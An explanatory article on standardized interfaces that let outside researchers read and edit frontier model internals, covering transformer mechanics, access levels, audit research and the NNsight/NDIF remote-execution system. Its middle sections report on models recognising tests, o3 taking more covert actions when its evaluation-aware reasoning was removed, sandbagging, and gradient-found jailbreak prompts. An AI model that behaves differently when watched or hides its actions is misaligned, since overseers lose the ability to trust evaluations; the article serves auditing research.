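# Standardized research interfaces to the internals of frontier AI models

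## What is a research interface to a model's internals?

A research interface to a model's internals is a documented set of requests that lets people outside an AI company inspect or alter what a model computes while the model stays on someone else's machines. The models are large language models, which are programs that continue text, and especially frontier models, the most capable ones at a given time. Companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic run their frontier models as online services, where a customer sends text and gets text back. Researchers need access to the computation in between to learn how the model arrived at its text, or what it would have produced if some step had gone differently.

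### From text to a prediction

Nearly all of these models are transformers, a type of neural network. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) describes how the type used in GPT-style systems works. The software first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a list of numbers, called a vector, for each one. This vector is the starting value of the token's residual stream, which every later step reads from and adds to.

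The streams then pass through a stack of layers, each with two blocks. In the attention block, several attention heads work side by side. For each token, a head computes how much weight to give that token and every earlier one, takes a weighted sum of information from their streams, and adds the result to the token's own stream. The MLP block (for multilayer perceptron, also called a feed-forward network) handles one token at a time. It multiplies the stream by a matrix, passes each resulting number through a simple nonlinear function, multiplies by a second matrix and adds the outcome back. *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models* (2026) condenses a whole layer into one line:

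h(ℓ) = h(ℓ−1) + attention(ℓ) + MLP(ℓ)

Here h(ℓ) is a token's residual stream after layer ℓ. After the last layer, a matrix converts the last token's stream into logits, one raw score for each token in the vocabulary. The softmax function turns the scores z into probabilities, p(i) = exp(z(i)) / Σ exp(z(j)). The service picks a token from that distribution, appends it to the text and runs the model again.

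Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, describe the residual stream as a communication channel that all layers use and that does no processing of its own. *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (2026) gives the stronger formal statement that, in a standard transformer, the residual stream is the only channel between components across layers and positions. The stream is the natural place to attach a research interface because someone who can read and overwrite it at every layer and token can observe and interrupt all communication between blocks.

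Three kinds of numbers come up throughout this subject: weights, activations and gradients. Weights are the learned numbers in the model's matrices. They stay the same from prompt to prompt, and anyone who copies them has a copy of the model. Activations are the intermediate numbers the model computes for a particular input, including the residual stream and the values inside the MLP blocks. A gradient measures how much an output, such as the logit of one word, would change if some other number changed slightly. Training uses gradients with respect to the weights. Researchers also take gradients with respect to the input, which Ferrando and colleagues explain measure how sensitive a prediction is to each part of the prompt.

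Reading a model's internals can produce a lot of data. *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) examines a model with 32 layers and a stream of 4,096 numbers per token, so taking one reading after each layer yields 131,072 numbers for every token of the prompt. GPT-3, a model from 2020, already had 96 layers.

### One prompt through a toy model

This example uses a toy model with made-up numbers. It has two layers, a residual stream of two numbers per token, and three candidates for the next word: "green", "blue" and "late". It leaves out normalization, a rescaling step that real models apply before each block, and its attention heads use fixed weightings, whereas real heads compute theirs from the text.

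The prompt is "Grass is". The stream for "Grass" starts at (2, 0) and the stream for "is" starts at (0, 1). The prediction comes from the last token, so we follow the stream for "is".

In layer 1, the attention head gives a weight of 0.75 to "Grass" and 0.25 to "is", and copies only the first number of each stream. It adds 0.75 × 2 + 0.25 × 0 = 1.5, which brings the stream to (1.5, 1). The MLP block has a single neuron, which sums the two numbers, subtracts 2, and replaces any negative result with zero. The block adds the neuron's output, 0.5, to the first number, which brings the stream to (2, 1).

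In layer 2, the attention head attends only to "is" and subtracts the second number from the stream, leaving (2, 0). The MLP neuron subtracts 1 from the first number, again setting negative results to zero, and adds the result to the first number, giving (3, 0). The logit for "green" is the first number, the logit for "blue" is its negative, and the logit for "late" is the second number. Softmax turns these logits, 3, −3 and 0, into probabilities of 95.0%, 0.2% and 4.7%.

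### What an ordinary commercial API returns

An API (application programming interface) is the set of calls that a customer's program can make to a service. For the toy prompt, an ordinary API would return the word "green", the reason generation stopped, and a count of tokens for billing. A researcher gets little more than this from Anthropic's Claude models. Claude Platform Docs' *Create a Message* lists text, a stop reason and usage figures, along with material for tools and caching, but no field for probabilities or activations.

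OpenAI's *Create chat completion* also lets a customer request log-probabilities, the logarithms of the softmax output, for up to 20 of the most likely tokens at each position. In the toy model these would be about −0.05 for "green", −3.05 for "late" and −6.05 for "blue". The differences between log-probabilities equal the differences between the logits, so a customer can see almost all of the model's last step but none of the earlier ones.

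Even this option is inconsistently available. OpenAI warns that parameter support can differ by model, particularly for newer reasoning models. In *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, a user reports that some GPT-5 series models return the error "logprobs are not supported with reasoning models", while GPT-5.1 returned values. On Google's forum, J_Kvt reports in *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models (3.1 Pro, 3.6 Flash)* that these two models return no logprobs, although Gemini 2.5 Flash does. These are individual users' reports, and there are too few of them to establish either company's policy.

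OpenAI's API also permits one small write. A parameter called logit bias lets a customer add a number between −100 and 100 to the logit of a chosen token before the model picks its next word. A bias of −100 on "green", the toy model's top answer, would leave "late" at 95.3% and "blue" at 4.7%. The bias doesn't change the computation that produces the logits.

Researchers call access to a model's outputs alone black-box access, which includes log-probabilities at most. Grey-box access adds some internal values, and white-box access covers all internals, including the weights. The kind of research interface proposed for closed models would be grey-box, with enough access for real experiments but not to the weights.

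### Four kinds of request

Fiotto-Kaufman, Loftus and colleagues (2024) write in *NNsight and NDIF* that researchers working on model internals tend to insert their own code between the steps of the network. That code may inspect activations, change them, collect gradients, modify weights or train small additional models. An interface could offer these operations as four kinds of request.

A read request returns internal values. In the toy model, a request for the residual stream at the token "is" after layer 1 would return (2, 1). A fuller version could also return gradients, which show what the values alone don't, namely how much each number affects the output. Adding 1 to the first number raises the logit for "green" by 2, while adding 1 to the second leaves that logit unchanged because layer 2 erases the second number.

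A write request changes a value in the middle of a run and lets the rest of the computation proceed. Researchers call this an intervention. Suppose the request replaces (2, 1) with (−2, 1) after layer 1:

| Point in the run (invented numbers) | Ordinary run | Run with the write |
|---|---|---|
| Stream for "is" after layer 1 | (2, 1) | (−2, 1) |
| After layer 2 attention | (2, 0) | (−2, 0) |
| After layer 2 MLP | (3, 0) | (−2, 0) |
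| Logits: green, blue, late | 3, −3, 0 | −2, 2, 0 |
| Probabilities: green, blue, late | 95.0%, 0.2%, 4.7% | 1.6%, 86.7%, 11.7% |

The model now answers "blue", whereas banning "green" at the logits made it answer "late". The write is evidence that the first number after layer 1 controls the choice between the two colors, which reading alone could not have settled. It also shows the error in extrapolating from the gradient. At a slope of 2, a change of −4 would have lowered the logit for "green" to −5, but it fell only to −2 because the layer 2 neuron switched off along the way. In real models, overwriting one spot may not remove the information, because later attention heads can fetch it again from other tokens' streams.

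In a steering request, the researcher names a concept and a strength, and the host supplies the vector. If the toy model's host had labeled the direction (1, 0) "green things", a request for that feature at strength −4 would turn (2, 1) into (−2, 1), the same edit as before, and the researcher would never need to see the vector. The labels often come from a sparse autoencoder, a small auxiliary network trained to rewrite activations as a few active features from a large dictionary. These features are useful because single entries of a real residual stream need not mean anything. Elhage and colleagues point out that rotating the whole stream, along with the matrices that read from and write to it, would leave the model's behavior unchanged.

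Training requests change the model's weights. Suppose the training example is "Grass is blue" and only one weight can change, the factor of 1 by which the layer 2 neuron multiplies its result before adding it to the stream. The gradient of the error with respect to that weight is about 1.95, so a step size of 0.1 lowers the weight to 0.81, and the probability of "green" drops from 95.0% to 94.0%. A write lasts for one run, but the new weight would affect every later prompt, including other people's. A host that accepts training requests therefore has to keep each researcher's changes separate from the shared model.

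### The interface, the software and the host

People often use one name for the interface, the software and the host, which are separate things. The interface is the agreement about requests and replies, which covers how to name a location in the model, what format the numbers take and which operations are allowed. The software carries out the requests inside a running model. The host is the organization that holds the weights, pays for the machines and decides who may connect. In the project of Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues, for instance, the NNsight library writes an experiment as a file called an intervention graph, and a service named NDIF executes the file on models it has already loaded.

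A second organization could accept the same files with its own software, on models that NDIF has never hosted. A company could also install the existing software and refuse every write request.

The word "standard" also has several meanings. A formal standard is a specification that a recognized body has adopted through a set procedure. A de facto standard becomes common because many people copy it, without any formal adoption. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues say their work defines a "technical standard", by which they mean a design precise enough for others to build on. Whether such a design also becomes a formal or de facto standard depends on who adopts it.

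All four kinds of request are already possible on open-weight models, whose developers publish the weights. Anyone with suitable hardware can load such a model and insert code wherever they like, without a host's consent. The hardware is a serious requirement, since a model with 530 billion weights needs about a terabyte of graphics-processor memory. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues reviewed 184 papers on interpretability, the study of how a model's internals produce its behavior. They found that 60.6% of those published since February 2023 used weak models, which scored below 40% on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge. They suspect that engineering and infrastructure are part of the reason.

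Outside researchers cannot read a closed model's activations, however good their hardware, because the activations exist only on the developer's machines and the developer's API does not return them. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues acknowledged in 2024 that their system gave no access to proprietary models such as GPT-4 or Claude, but they thought companies could technically support the approach while keeping their weights secret.

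### Structured access

The idea of giving people partial access to a model, under the developer's control, goes back to *Structured Access* (Shevlane, 2022). Under structured access, people use an AI system through a controlled channel and do not receive a copy. The argument relies on a file of weights being both information that people can copy and share and a tool that they can run. A cloud service can let people use the tool without giving them the information.

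Shevlane thought that selective publication could not achieve the same result, because users who know enough to benefit from a model generally know enough to misuse it. When Microsoft researchers released the chatbot DialoGPT, they withheld the last piece of code needed to produce text because they were concerned about offensive output, but users could find substitutes online. Developers also cannot take back published weights, whereas they can withdraw a capability or block a user if they offer the model as a service.

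Shevlane mainly wanted to prevent harmful use by limiting what users may do with a system and their ability to modify or rebuild it. But the same chapter proposes that outside researchers run interpretability tests remotely on an otherwise private model. In one arrangement, the researcher uploads an analysis tool, and the developer runs it and sends back the results. In another, approved researchers get deeper access through the cloud interface and promise not to share anything that would help others reproduce the model. Shevlane also suggested a central hub that would host models from many developers.

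One objection is that this leaves power with the developers, who may have commercial reasons to decide badly. Shevlane accepted the concern and replied that governments could set the terms, for instance by requiring a minimum level of access for outside researchers who run interpretability tests. He left open how deep such tests could go before the results revealed too much about how to recreate the model. They might reach specific neurons, or only the activations of whole layers.

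## Which research needs access to internals, and how deep?

Researchers can measure how often a chatbot gives wrong medical advice from its replies alone, but they need access to its internals to find which part of the network produced the advice. An interface built for the first kind of study would be of little use for the second, so its design depends on which research it should support. The first people to examine this question in detail recommended an interface without access to internals.

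### The "research API" of 2023

*Structured Access for Third-Party Research on Frontier AI Models* (Bucknall and Trager, 2023) gives what appears to be the first detailed specification of a "research API". It begins by sorting access into five categories. Sampling means sending prompts and collecting outputs, including probabilities. Fine-tuning means training the model further. Inspecting and modifying correspond to read and write requests, but also cover the weights. The fifth category, "meta", includes training data, technical details, snapshots from earlier in training, and families of related models that differ in a single respect, such as size.

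The pair then recorded which kinds of access 66 safety papers had used. They started from the publications of five AI organizations, including OpenAI and Anthropic, and added papers that cited them. In 32 of the 66, the researchers or their employer had built the model. Another 22 used open models, six used an API, and six combined these kinds of access. Five of the six API papers were evaluations (tests of a model's capabilities or safety). None of the 25 papers on interpretability or the 19 on alignment (making models behave as people intend) relied on an API alone. Almost three-quarters of the alignment papers involved fine-tuning.

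These counts reflect the access researchers already had, so they leave out projects that never started. Twelve interviews fill part of the gap. Seven interviewees, all academics, said that access largely determined which projects they took on. One described a test in which the user tells a model that x stands for some word and then keeps using x. GPT-4 had little trouble with this, but the large open models of the time struggled, so there was not much point in searching them for the mechanism behind the ability.

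Eight interviewees complained about missing information. Bucknall and Trager mention one author whose explanation of a model's odd behavior assumed that its developer had trained it on human feedback. The author learned after publication that this assumption was wrong. A sentence of documentation would have prevented the mistake, while access to activations might not have.

Interpretability researchers wanted the most access. One said "you'd need everything", including the ability to run code on the model. Interviewees disagreed about whether such work could be done without revealing the model's exact internal values. One thought that causal tracing, which uses interventions to find the internal states that matter for an answer, could show where those states are without revealing their values. Another expected any such system to reveal much of the model's architecture.

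Bucknall and Trager's final specification includes better information about models, output logits with control over sampling, versions that stay available, fine-tuning, and access to model families. They left out reading and changing internals because these are sensitive and the methods that use them were immature. In August 2023, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google offered neither through an API. Immaturity was a reasonable objection then, when one interviewee said that no interpretability technique was ready for the largest models. It is a weaker objection now that Anthropic applies such techniques to its own frontier models, but the concern about sensitivity still applies.

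### What black-box audits miss

Bucknall also co-wrote the best-known case for deeper access, *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell et al., 2024). The paper starts from the fact that an auditor can try only a tiny share of the possible prompts. Queries can show that a failure exists, but no finite number of them can show that there are none. The paper gives several arguments that black-box access is insufficient, but only some of them call for access to internals.

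Access to internals helps auditors find ways to make a model misbehave. They can search for prompts by trial and error, but gradients let them see which changes to a prompt push the model toward the failure. Latent-space attacks alter the activations directly, which can expose failures that are hard to trigger with text. Part of the advantage of having gradients is speed, since attackers without them can estimate them from many queries. Casper and colleagues also report that several of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2 came from running a gradient method on an open model and reusing the resulting prompts, which required no access to the target model's gradients.

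Interpretability research also needs access to internals. Casper and colleagues give the example of sycophancy, a model's tendency to pander to its user's opinions. An auditor with black-box access can only collect conversations and check them for pandering. With access to activations, the auditor could train a classifier on them to predict whether the user is liberal or conservative. If no classifier could do this, that would be stronger evidence that the model does not adapt its answers to the user's politics. But a model that has just read a user's political views will probably represent them somewhere, whether or not it panders. A successful classifier would therefore show little about pandering unless the auditor also intervened on that representation to see whether the answers changed.

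Testing for dormant abilities requires only fine-tuning access. Developers train models to refuse harmful requests, but further training on a small number of examples can undo much of this, so an auditor who fine-tunes a model can learn what it is still able to do. The auditor sends the examples, and the host runs the training without sharing any activations. The host must accept harmful examples, which a commercial fine-tuning service may filter out.

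Other arguments depend on documents and data. Auditors of public training sets have found hateful material and child-abuse content that earlier checks had missed. Records of a developer's own tests help outsiders choose different tests. Casper and colleagues call access to such documents and data outside-the-box access, and a research interface would not provide it.

They also define an intermediate form of access that closely fits such an interface. Under "de facto white-box" access, an auditor can run any process on the model but cannot copy its parameters. They say this permits every technique that full white-box access does, except the copying.

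### Models that recognize a test

Behavioral testing relies on a model acting the same way in a test as in ordinary use. Evaluation awareness, where a model recognizes that it is being tested whether or not it says so, undermines that reliance. Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026), written with the auditing organization AVERI, argues that outside evaluators now need access to internals to check for deception and other routes to a loss of control. Apollo tests frontier models for deception before their release, so it would benefit from the access it recommends.

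Much of the evidence comes from Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model. Many recent models write out a chain of thought, their reasoning before the answer, and sometimes write there that the situation looks like a test. Anthropic also searched for this recognition in the activations, using probes, which are simple detectors its researchers built from contrasting sets of prompts, and a second model that puts activations into words. Apollo Research reports rates of 6.5% for unverbalized awareness of being tested and 0.8% for verbalized awareness.

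*Evaluation Awareness*, an unofficial summary of the system card that Anthropic published for the model, breaks these figures down by conversational turn in Anthropic's behavioral audits:

| Sign of evaluation awareness | Share of turns |
|---|---|
| None | 83.0% |
| Ambiguous in the activations | 9.4% |
| In the activations only | 6.5% |
| In the text only | 0.8% |
| In both | 0.3% |

Internal methods found clear signs of suspicion in 7.6% of turns, and a person reading only the text would have noticed about one in seven of these. But the methods missed most of the turns in which the text expressed suspicion outright, and they left more turns ambiguous than they clearly flagged, so an evaluator would want evidence from both the internals and the text.

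Evaluation awareness is a problem for testing only if it changes what the model does. Apollo cites an experiment it ran with OpenAI on the reasoning model o3. Removing evaluation-aware passages from the model's reasoning raised its rate of covert actions (roughly, those it hides from the people it works for) from 13.2% to 24.2%. Inserting such passages, in a comparison with a different baseline, lowered the rate from 24.5% to 18.6%.

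The experiment is good evidence that o3 behaved better when its reasoning mentioned a test. But because the researchers edited text, it only weakly supports giving outsiders access to activations. To repeat it, an outsider would need the raw chain of thought and a way to make the model continue from an altered version. Ordinary APIs do not offer this, but a developer could add it without exposing any activations or weights.

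Anthropic's work on Claude Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview is a closer match to the demand for internals. Anthropic suppressed the models' internal representations of being in a test, and Apollo reports that certain forms of misaligned behavior then increased somewhat. Apollo wants developers that use this technique to offer outside evaluators an equivalent, which would amount to a steering request. It also asks for access to activations by default wherever evaluators have reason to suspect evaluation awareness or sandbagging (deliberate underperformance on a test).

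Apollo goes further and tells evaluators to assume that awareness is always present and always affects black-box results. This may be a sensible precaution, but Mythos Preview showed no sign of awareness in 83% of turns, so its figures do not establish that the assumption is true.

### A bias audit from the inside

Internals can also help with more ordinary audits. In *White-Box Sensitivity Auditing with Steering Vectors*, Cyberey, Ji and Evans (2026) tested whether models rely on gender or race in simulated criminal trials, credit scoring, college admissions and medical diagnosis. A standard black-box test changes the person's gender or race in the prompt, either directly or through a cue such as dialect, and compares the outputs. Their method removes explicit mentions of gender or race from the prompt and varies the concept inside the model.

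The researchers first derived a vector v for the concept from a separate collection of texts. For each test case, they took the activation h at one layer and replaced it with

h′ = h − ρv̂ + λv

Here v̂ is v scaled to length 1, and ρ measures how far h already lies along that direction compared with neutral texts. Subtracting ρv̂ moves the case to a neutral point. The researchers then raised λ from −1 to 1 in steps of 0.2 (for gender, from masculine to feminine) and let the model finish at each step. The slope of the output against λ is the model's sensitivity to the concept, which should be close to zero for gender in a lending decision.

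On credit scoring, changing the stated gender moved Llama-3.1-8B's predictions of bad credit by only 0.7 percentage points, while steering gave a sensitivity of 5.1 points, with men faring worse. On the trial task, switching the defendant's dialect changed the conviction rate of Saul-7B, a model trained on legal texts, by less than 3 points, while steering toward the model's representation of "black" gave a sensitivity of about 20. Most models showed little bias on admissions and medical diagnosis by either method, which suggests that steering does not show bias regardless of the task.

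The scores of 20 and 3 are not directly comparable, because one is a slope and the other is a gap between two groups. The difference does not mean that the black-box test missed six-sevenths of the bias. Saul-7B's score on convictions also dropped from 19.7 to 4.6 when Cyberey and colleagues derived the race vector from another dataset. It kept the same sign, whereas the black-box result reversed when the prompt named the defendant's race instead of implying it through dialect. All the models were open-weight and had only 7 or 8 billion parameters.

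A follow-up test complicates the case for internals, because it showed that a prompt could also reveal the bias. The researchers replaced the stated gender in the credit profiles with first names. With names that belong almost exclusively to women or to men, the black-box gap for Llama-3.1-8B grew to 4.3 points, close to the result from steering. But an auditor had to think of the right prompt, while steering had revealed the bias without anyone having to guess which words would trigger it.

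### Three access levels

*Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) proposes a common three-level scale for what outside evaluators receive. Each level combines model access, information and time, and each higher level includes everything in the one below.

| Level | Access to the model | Information | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
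| AL1 | Queries before release, raw chain of thought, versions from different stages of training, a version without harmlessness training, and the option to turn safety filters off | Minimal, such as the system prompt and the topics excluded from training | At least 20 business days |
| AL2 | Fine-tuning on unfiltered data, choice of sampling algorithm, log-probabilities, and the safety filters' responses | Substantial, such as how the developer ran its own evaluations | At least 20 business days |
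| AL3 | Activations, gradients and logits in full, fine-tuning with a custom objective, and direct access to the filters | Comprehensive, such as full internal reports and a detailed breakdown of the training data | More than 20 business days |

The paper suggests AL1 for minor updates, AL2 for significant jumps in capability, and AL3 for the largest jumps or when the release decision depends on the results. It matches these levels to the standards of "appropriate" access in the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI. It describes AL2 as clearly within companies' reach, although practice has sometimes fallen short even of AL1, as when outside evaluators had about a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5. It reports no known case, as of January 2026, in which outside evaluators had tried white-box access on a closed model.

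The scale has no level for a service that returns activations but withholds gradients, which would offer more than AL2 and less than AL3. Charnock and colleagues list observing activations as a grey-box method, but AL2, their grey-box level, does not include it. The labels also vary between papers. Charnock and colleagues count fine-tuning on custom data as grey-box, while Casper and colleagues place fine-tuning at the de facto white-box level. A developer and a researcher who agree on "grey-box access" may therefore mean different things, and they would do better to list the permitted operations.

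### The minimum for each task

The following table shows the minimum access that each of the main kinds of research in this section requires. Researchers could often work faster or more reliably with more access.

| Research task | Minimum access | Use of internals |
|---|---|---|
| Measure capabilities or behavior on chosen prompts | Automated queries, with many samples | None |
| Study how an ability changes with model size | Queries to a family of models, with their relative sizes | None |
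| Trace a harmful output to its source in the training data | The data, or controlled searches of it | None |
| Test whether stated evaluation awareness changes conduct | Raw chain of thought that the researcher can edit | None |
| Look for dormant harmful abilities | Fine-tuning on unfiltered examples | None visible to the researcher |
| Detect unstated evaluation awareness | Activations | Read |
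| Search for failure-causing prompts with gradients | Gradients with respect to the prompt | Read |
| Run a test with evaluation awareness suppressed | A steering request | Write |
| Test whether a hidden concept affects a decision | Activations at one or more layers, and the ability to change them | Read and write |
| Find failures by attacking the activations | Gradients with respect to activations, and the ability to change them | Read and write |
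| Explain the mechanism behind a behavior | Repeated access throughout the model, for some methods including the weights | Read and write |

Five of the eleven tasks, including the most common kind of evaluation, don't require the researcher to see or change activations. This supports the argument that much useful work needs no access to internals. One of Bucknall and Trager's interviewees saw "lots of low-hanging fruit" in testing models using only inputs and outputs. The obstacle to such work may be money, since a doctoral student told them that collecting enough samples for statistically significant results could get expensive. Cheaper queries, stable versions and better documentation would help more of these researchers than access to activations would, and would expose less of the developer's technology.

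The reply is weaker for safety testing of the most capable models. Bucknall and Trager themselves concluded that sampling might not be enough for future evaluations, and evaluation awareness is one concrete reason. A safe model and a model that behaves well because it has noticed the test can produce the same text. To tell them apart, an evaluator has to build a test that the model does not recognize or find evidence outside the model's output.

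## How can an experiment run on a model its author never holds?

With remote execution, a researcher sends an experiment to the machine that holds the model and gets back only the results they asked for. The Python library NNsight and the NDIF service provide this for open-weight models. *NDIF resilient ecosystem* describes the pair as a middle ground between open and closed models, because researchers can change how a model runs "without taking custody" of it.

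Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues built the system because they saw interpretability research falling behind the growth in model size. From the 411 works cited in a 2024 review by Ferrando and colleagues, they kept the 184 papers from 2019 or later that ran experiments on open-weight transformers, and recorded the largest model in each. In 2019–2020 the median publicly released model was 2.7 times as large as the median studied model, and by 2024 it was 10.3 times as large. The sample comes from one review's reference list, and they did not ask researchers why they chose small models. Some may have had scientific reasons, such as a method that needs thousands of runs, so cheaper access might close only part of the gap.

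### Writing the experiment

Researchers who work on a model locally often use hooks. These are small functions that PyTorch, a widely used neural network library, calls whenever the model reaches a chosen step. NNsight replaces the hooks with a marked block of Python code called a tracing context. In the design Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues published, NNsight records the instructions in this block for later instead of letting Python run them right away.

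Their example uses Llama-3.1-8B, an open-weight model with 8 billion weights, and the prompt "The truth is the". The core of the experiment takes three lines, shown here with slightly different names:

```
with model.trace("The truth is the", remote=True):
    mlp_out.input[:, -1, neurons] = 10
    logits = model.output.save()
```

`mlp_out` stands for the last matrix of the MLP block in layer 16, counting from zero. Its input is the neuron values that the block has just computed. The brackets select neurons 394, 5490 and 8929 at the last token of every prompt in the batch. The second line sets their values to 10, and the third gets the model's output. The model computes the rest of the run from the altered values, and its answer changes from "truth" to "lie".

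Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues use this example to compare code. The same edit takes six lines with PyTorch hooks. The example shows that setting three neurons to 10 can reverse this answer. A researcher would have to run more tests, such as setting the neurons to zero and trying other prompts, to find out whether the model normally relies on them to tell truth from falsehood.

The researcher's computer never loads the 8 billion weights. Instead, NNsight builds a "meta" version of the model, which has the name and shape of every part but none of the weights. When the code refers to the input of a matrix, NNsight supplies a placeholder for a value that will exist later. Any operation on a placeholder produces another placeholder and adds a step to the record. NNsight can also test the steps on fake values, which have a shape and a data type but no content. This catches some mistakes, such as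 a vector of the wrong length, before the request leaves the researcher's computer.

### The intervention graph

Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues call the finished record an intervention graph. To define it, they start from the model's own computation graph, a map of its calculations:

C = (V, A, E), with E ⊆ (V × A) ∪ (A × V)

V contains the variable nodes, which are values, and A contains the apply nodes, which are operations. E contains the arrows, each of which leads from a value to an operation or from an operation to a value. An operation can take many values as input and produces one. A value comes from at most one operation and can be used by many.

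A researcher's edit is a small graph of the same kind, C′ = (V′, A′, E′). Two sets of arrows attach it to the model:

- Getters, G ⊆ V × A′, carry values from the model into the edit.
- Setters, S ⊆ V′ × A, carry results from the edit back into the model's operations.

The edit and its connections make up one intervention, I = {C′, G, S}. The intervention graph is the union of all the edits in an experiment, and interleaving means joining them to the model's graph.

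In the toy model from the first section, one write request changed the stream for "is" after layer 1 from (2, 1) to (−2, 1). In the graph of this edit, a getter leads from the value (2, 1) to the operation "replace the first number with −2". That operation produces (−2, 1), and setters carry it into the layer 2 operations that would have used the old value. A plain read request needs only a getter.

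The combined graph must not contain a cycle, because a value in a cycle would depend on itself. Formally, for every getter (v, a′) and setter (w′, b) of an edit, there must be no path from b, where the edit writes, to v, where it reads, and no path from w′ to a′. In the toy model, an edit could not read the stream after layer 2 and use it to change layer 1 in the same run, because layer 2 cannot compute that value until layer 1 has finished.

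A researcher can do this experiment in two runs, saving the value from the first and inserting it in the second. NNsight can bundle several runs into a single request, called a session, so the value does not have to travel to the researcher's computer and back.

The check has to consider all the edits together. Suppose one edit feeds the output of attention head A into the input of head B in the same layer, and another feeds B's output into A's input. Either edit would work alone, since the heads normally run in parallel. With both edits, neither head can run because each needs the other's output first.

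### What happens on the server

Once the tracing block ends, the published system runs the experiment in five steps.

1. NNsight serializes the graph, which means turning it into a file that it can send. The file uses JSON, a common text format for structured data.
2. NDIF puts the request in a queue and passes it to the machines that hold the chosen model. If the model is split across several graphics processors (GPUs), each part receives the whole graph.
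3. The server attaches temporary hooks wherever the graph connects to the model, and the run begins. At each hook the server carries out the steps of the graph that it can now complete, then lets the model continue.
4. The server deletes each intermediate value when no later step needs it. The `save()` command in the researcher's code prevents this for the values it marks.
5. NDIF stores the saved values and notifies the researcher's computer, which downloads them.

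When an edit needs a value that is split across GPUs, the server gathers the pieces, applies the edit to the whole value and splits the result again. The researcher can therefore write the same code whether the model runs on one GPU or eight.

### Sharing one copy of the model

Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues set three requirements for the system. Separation means keeping the experiment apart from the code that runs the model, so either can change without the other. Expressiveness means that researchers can do everything they could do in PyTorch on their own hardware. NNsight therefore wraps all 217 of PyTorch's basic tensor operations (a tensor is a grid of numbers) and supports gradients and training. Co-tenancy means running several people's experiments safely on one loaded copy of the model.

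Letting users share one copy of a model greatly reduces cost. Anthropic's internal system Garçon, which Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues describe as one of the two closest predecessors to their own, lets users attach arbitrary code to a model on a remote cluster. Because that code could disrupt other people's experiments, each user needs a separate copy of the model. If the model fills a terabyte of GPU memory, ten simultaneous users need ten terabytes.

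The other predecessor, Petals, spreads a model's layers over computers that volunteers contribute. Researchers run their own code on their own machines, so it cannot harm anyone else's experiment. The drawback is that changing the residual stream requires sending it to the researcher's machine and back. For 32 prompts of 20 tokens each, on a model with 4,096 two-byte numbers per token, each edited layer requires sending about 5 megabytes in each direction.

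NDIF avoids these transfers by running the experiment where the model is hosted. Its published design relies on the intervention graph to keep users' experiments separate. The graph adds steps to a single run without changing the model's own graph, so the next user starts from an unaltered model. Users who need access to the weights work on a copy, which protects other users from their changes but would not keep the weights secret. Secrecy does not matter for models that anyone can download, but the host of a closed model would have to block this kind of access.

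In the published version, users shared the loaded model, which ran their requests one at a time. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues simulated between 1 and 100 users who each read a random layer of Llama-3.1-8B. The median response time rose roughly linearly with the number of users, and individual response times became less predictable.

They planned to combine several users' prompts in one batch, with each experiment confined to its own rows. The *nnsight* library already does this for several prompts from one researcher, according to its page on PyPI, the main public repository of Python software.

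### Speed in the 2024–25 benchmarks

The benchmarks timed activation patching, a common experiment that copies activations from one prompt's run into another's. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues illustrate it with the prompts "The Louvre is located in the city of" and "The Colosseum is located in the city of". They copy the layer 5 vector for the last token of "Colosseum" into the corresponding place in the Louvre prompt's run. The model then answers "Rome" instead of "Paris".

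The timings used batches of 32 sentences from a standard dataset and a machine with four Nvidia H100 GPUs. In the first runs, which were all local, NNsight and three other libraries (baukit, pyvene and TransformerLens) each took between 0.33 and 0.35 seconds per batch on Llama-3.1-8B. Loading the model took 20.6 seconds with TransformerLens and 4.5 to 6 seconds with the other three libraries, probably because TransformerLens converts the weights of different models to a common format.

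They then compared local runs with NDIF runs on OPT, a family of open-weight models in many sizes. The table gives times in seconds, and the totals are sums of their figures.

| Model size (weights) | Local setup | Local patching | Local total | NDIF setup | NDIF patching | NDIF total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 125 million | 0.64 | 0.02 | 0.66 | 0.15 | 0.54 | 0.69 |
| 350 million | 0.85 | 0.04 | 0.89 | 0.30 | 0.59 | 0.89 |
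| 1.3 billion | 1.24 | 0.07 | 1.31 | 0.41 | 0.63 | 1.04 |
| 2.7 billion | 1.87 | 0.12 | 1.99 | 0.36 | 0.49 | 0.85 |
| 13 billion | 5.97 | 0.43 | 6.40 | 0.37 | 0.77 | 1.14 |
| 66 billion | 23.70 | 1.89 | 25.59 | 0.42 | 2.74 | 3.16 |

Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues conclude that remote execution on NDIF is faster for models with about 3 billion parameters (weights) or more. In their own figures, the crossover is lower, between 350 million and 1.3 billion, if one counts setup and a single batch. For patching alone, NDIF was slower at every size.

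NDIF is faster only because the model is already loaded, so its advantage shrinks as a researcher runs more batches. With the 66-billion-parameter model, NDIF saved about 23 seconds of setup but took 0.85 seconds longer per batch, so a researcher with their own machine would be ahead from the 28th batch on. People who need only a few runs, or who have no such machine, gain much more from NDIF. The local timings leave out any wait for a machine on a shared cluster, but NDIF can have queues too, as the simulation with 100 users shows.

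In the comparison with Petals, both systems ran privately on a server with one GPU, over a connection of about 60 megabytes per second. They performed about equally well at ordinary text prediction. NDIF was much faster at patching because it compared the results on the server and returned only a score. This supports running edits on the server that hosts the model. It is weak evidence of how fast Petals is in normal use, because Petals was built mainly for ordinary prediction and the test did not spread its layers over volunteers' computers as usual.

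### NDIF in late 2026

NDIF now offers free remote access to researchers and students. Its home page, *Cracking open AI's black box*, lists one machine with eight H200 GPUs and six machines with four A40 GPUs each, or 32 GPUs in total. The machines are part of Delta, a computing cluster at the University of Illinois.

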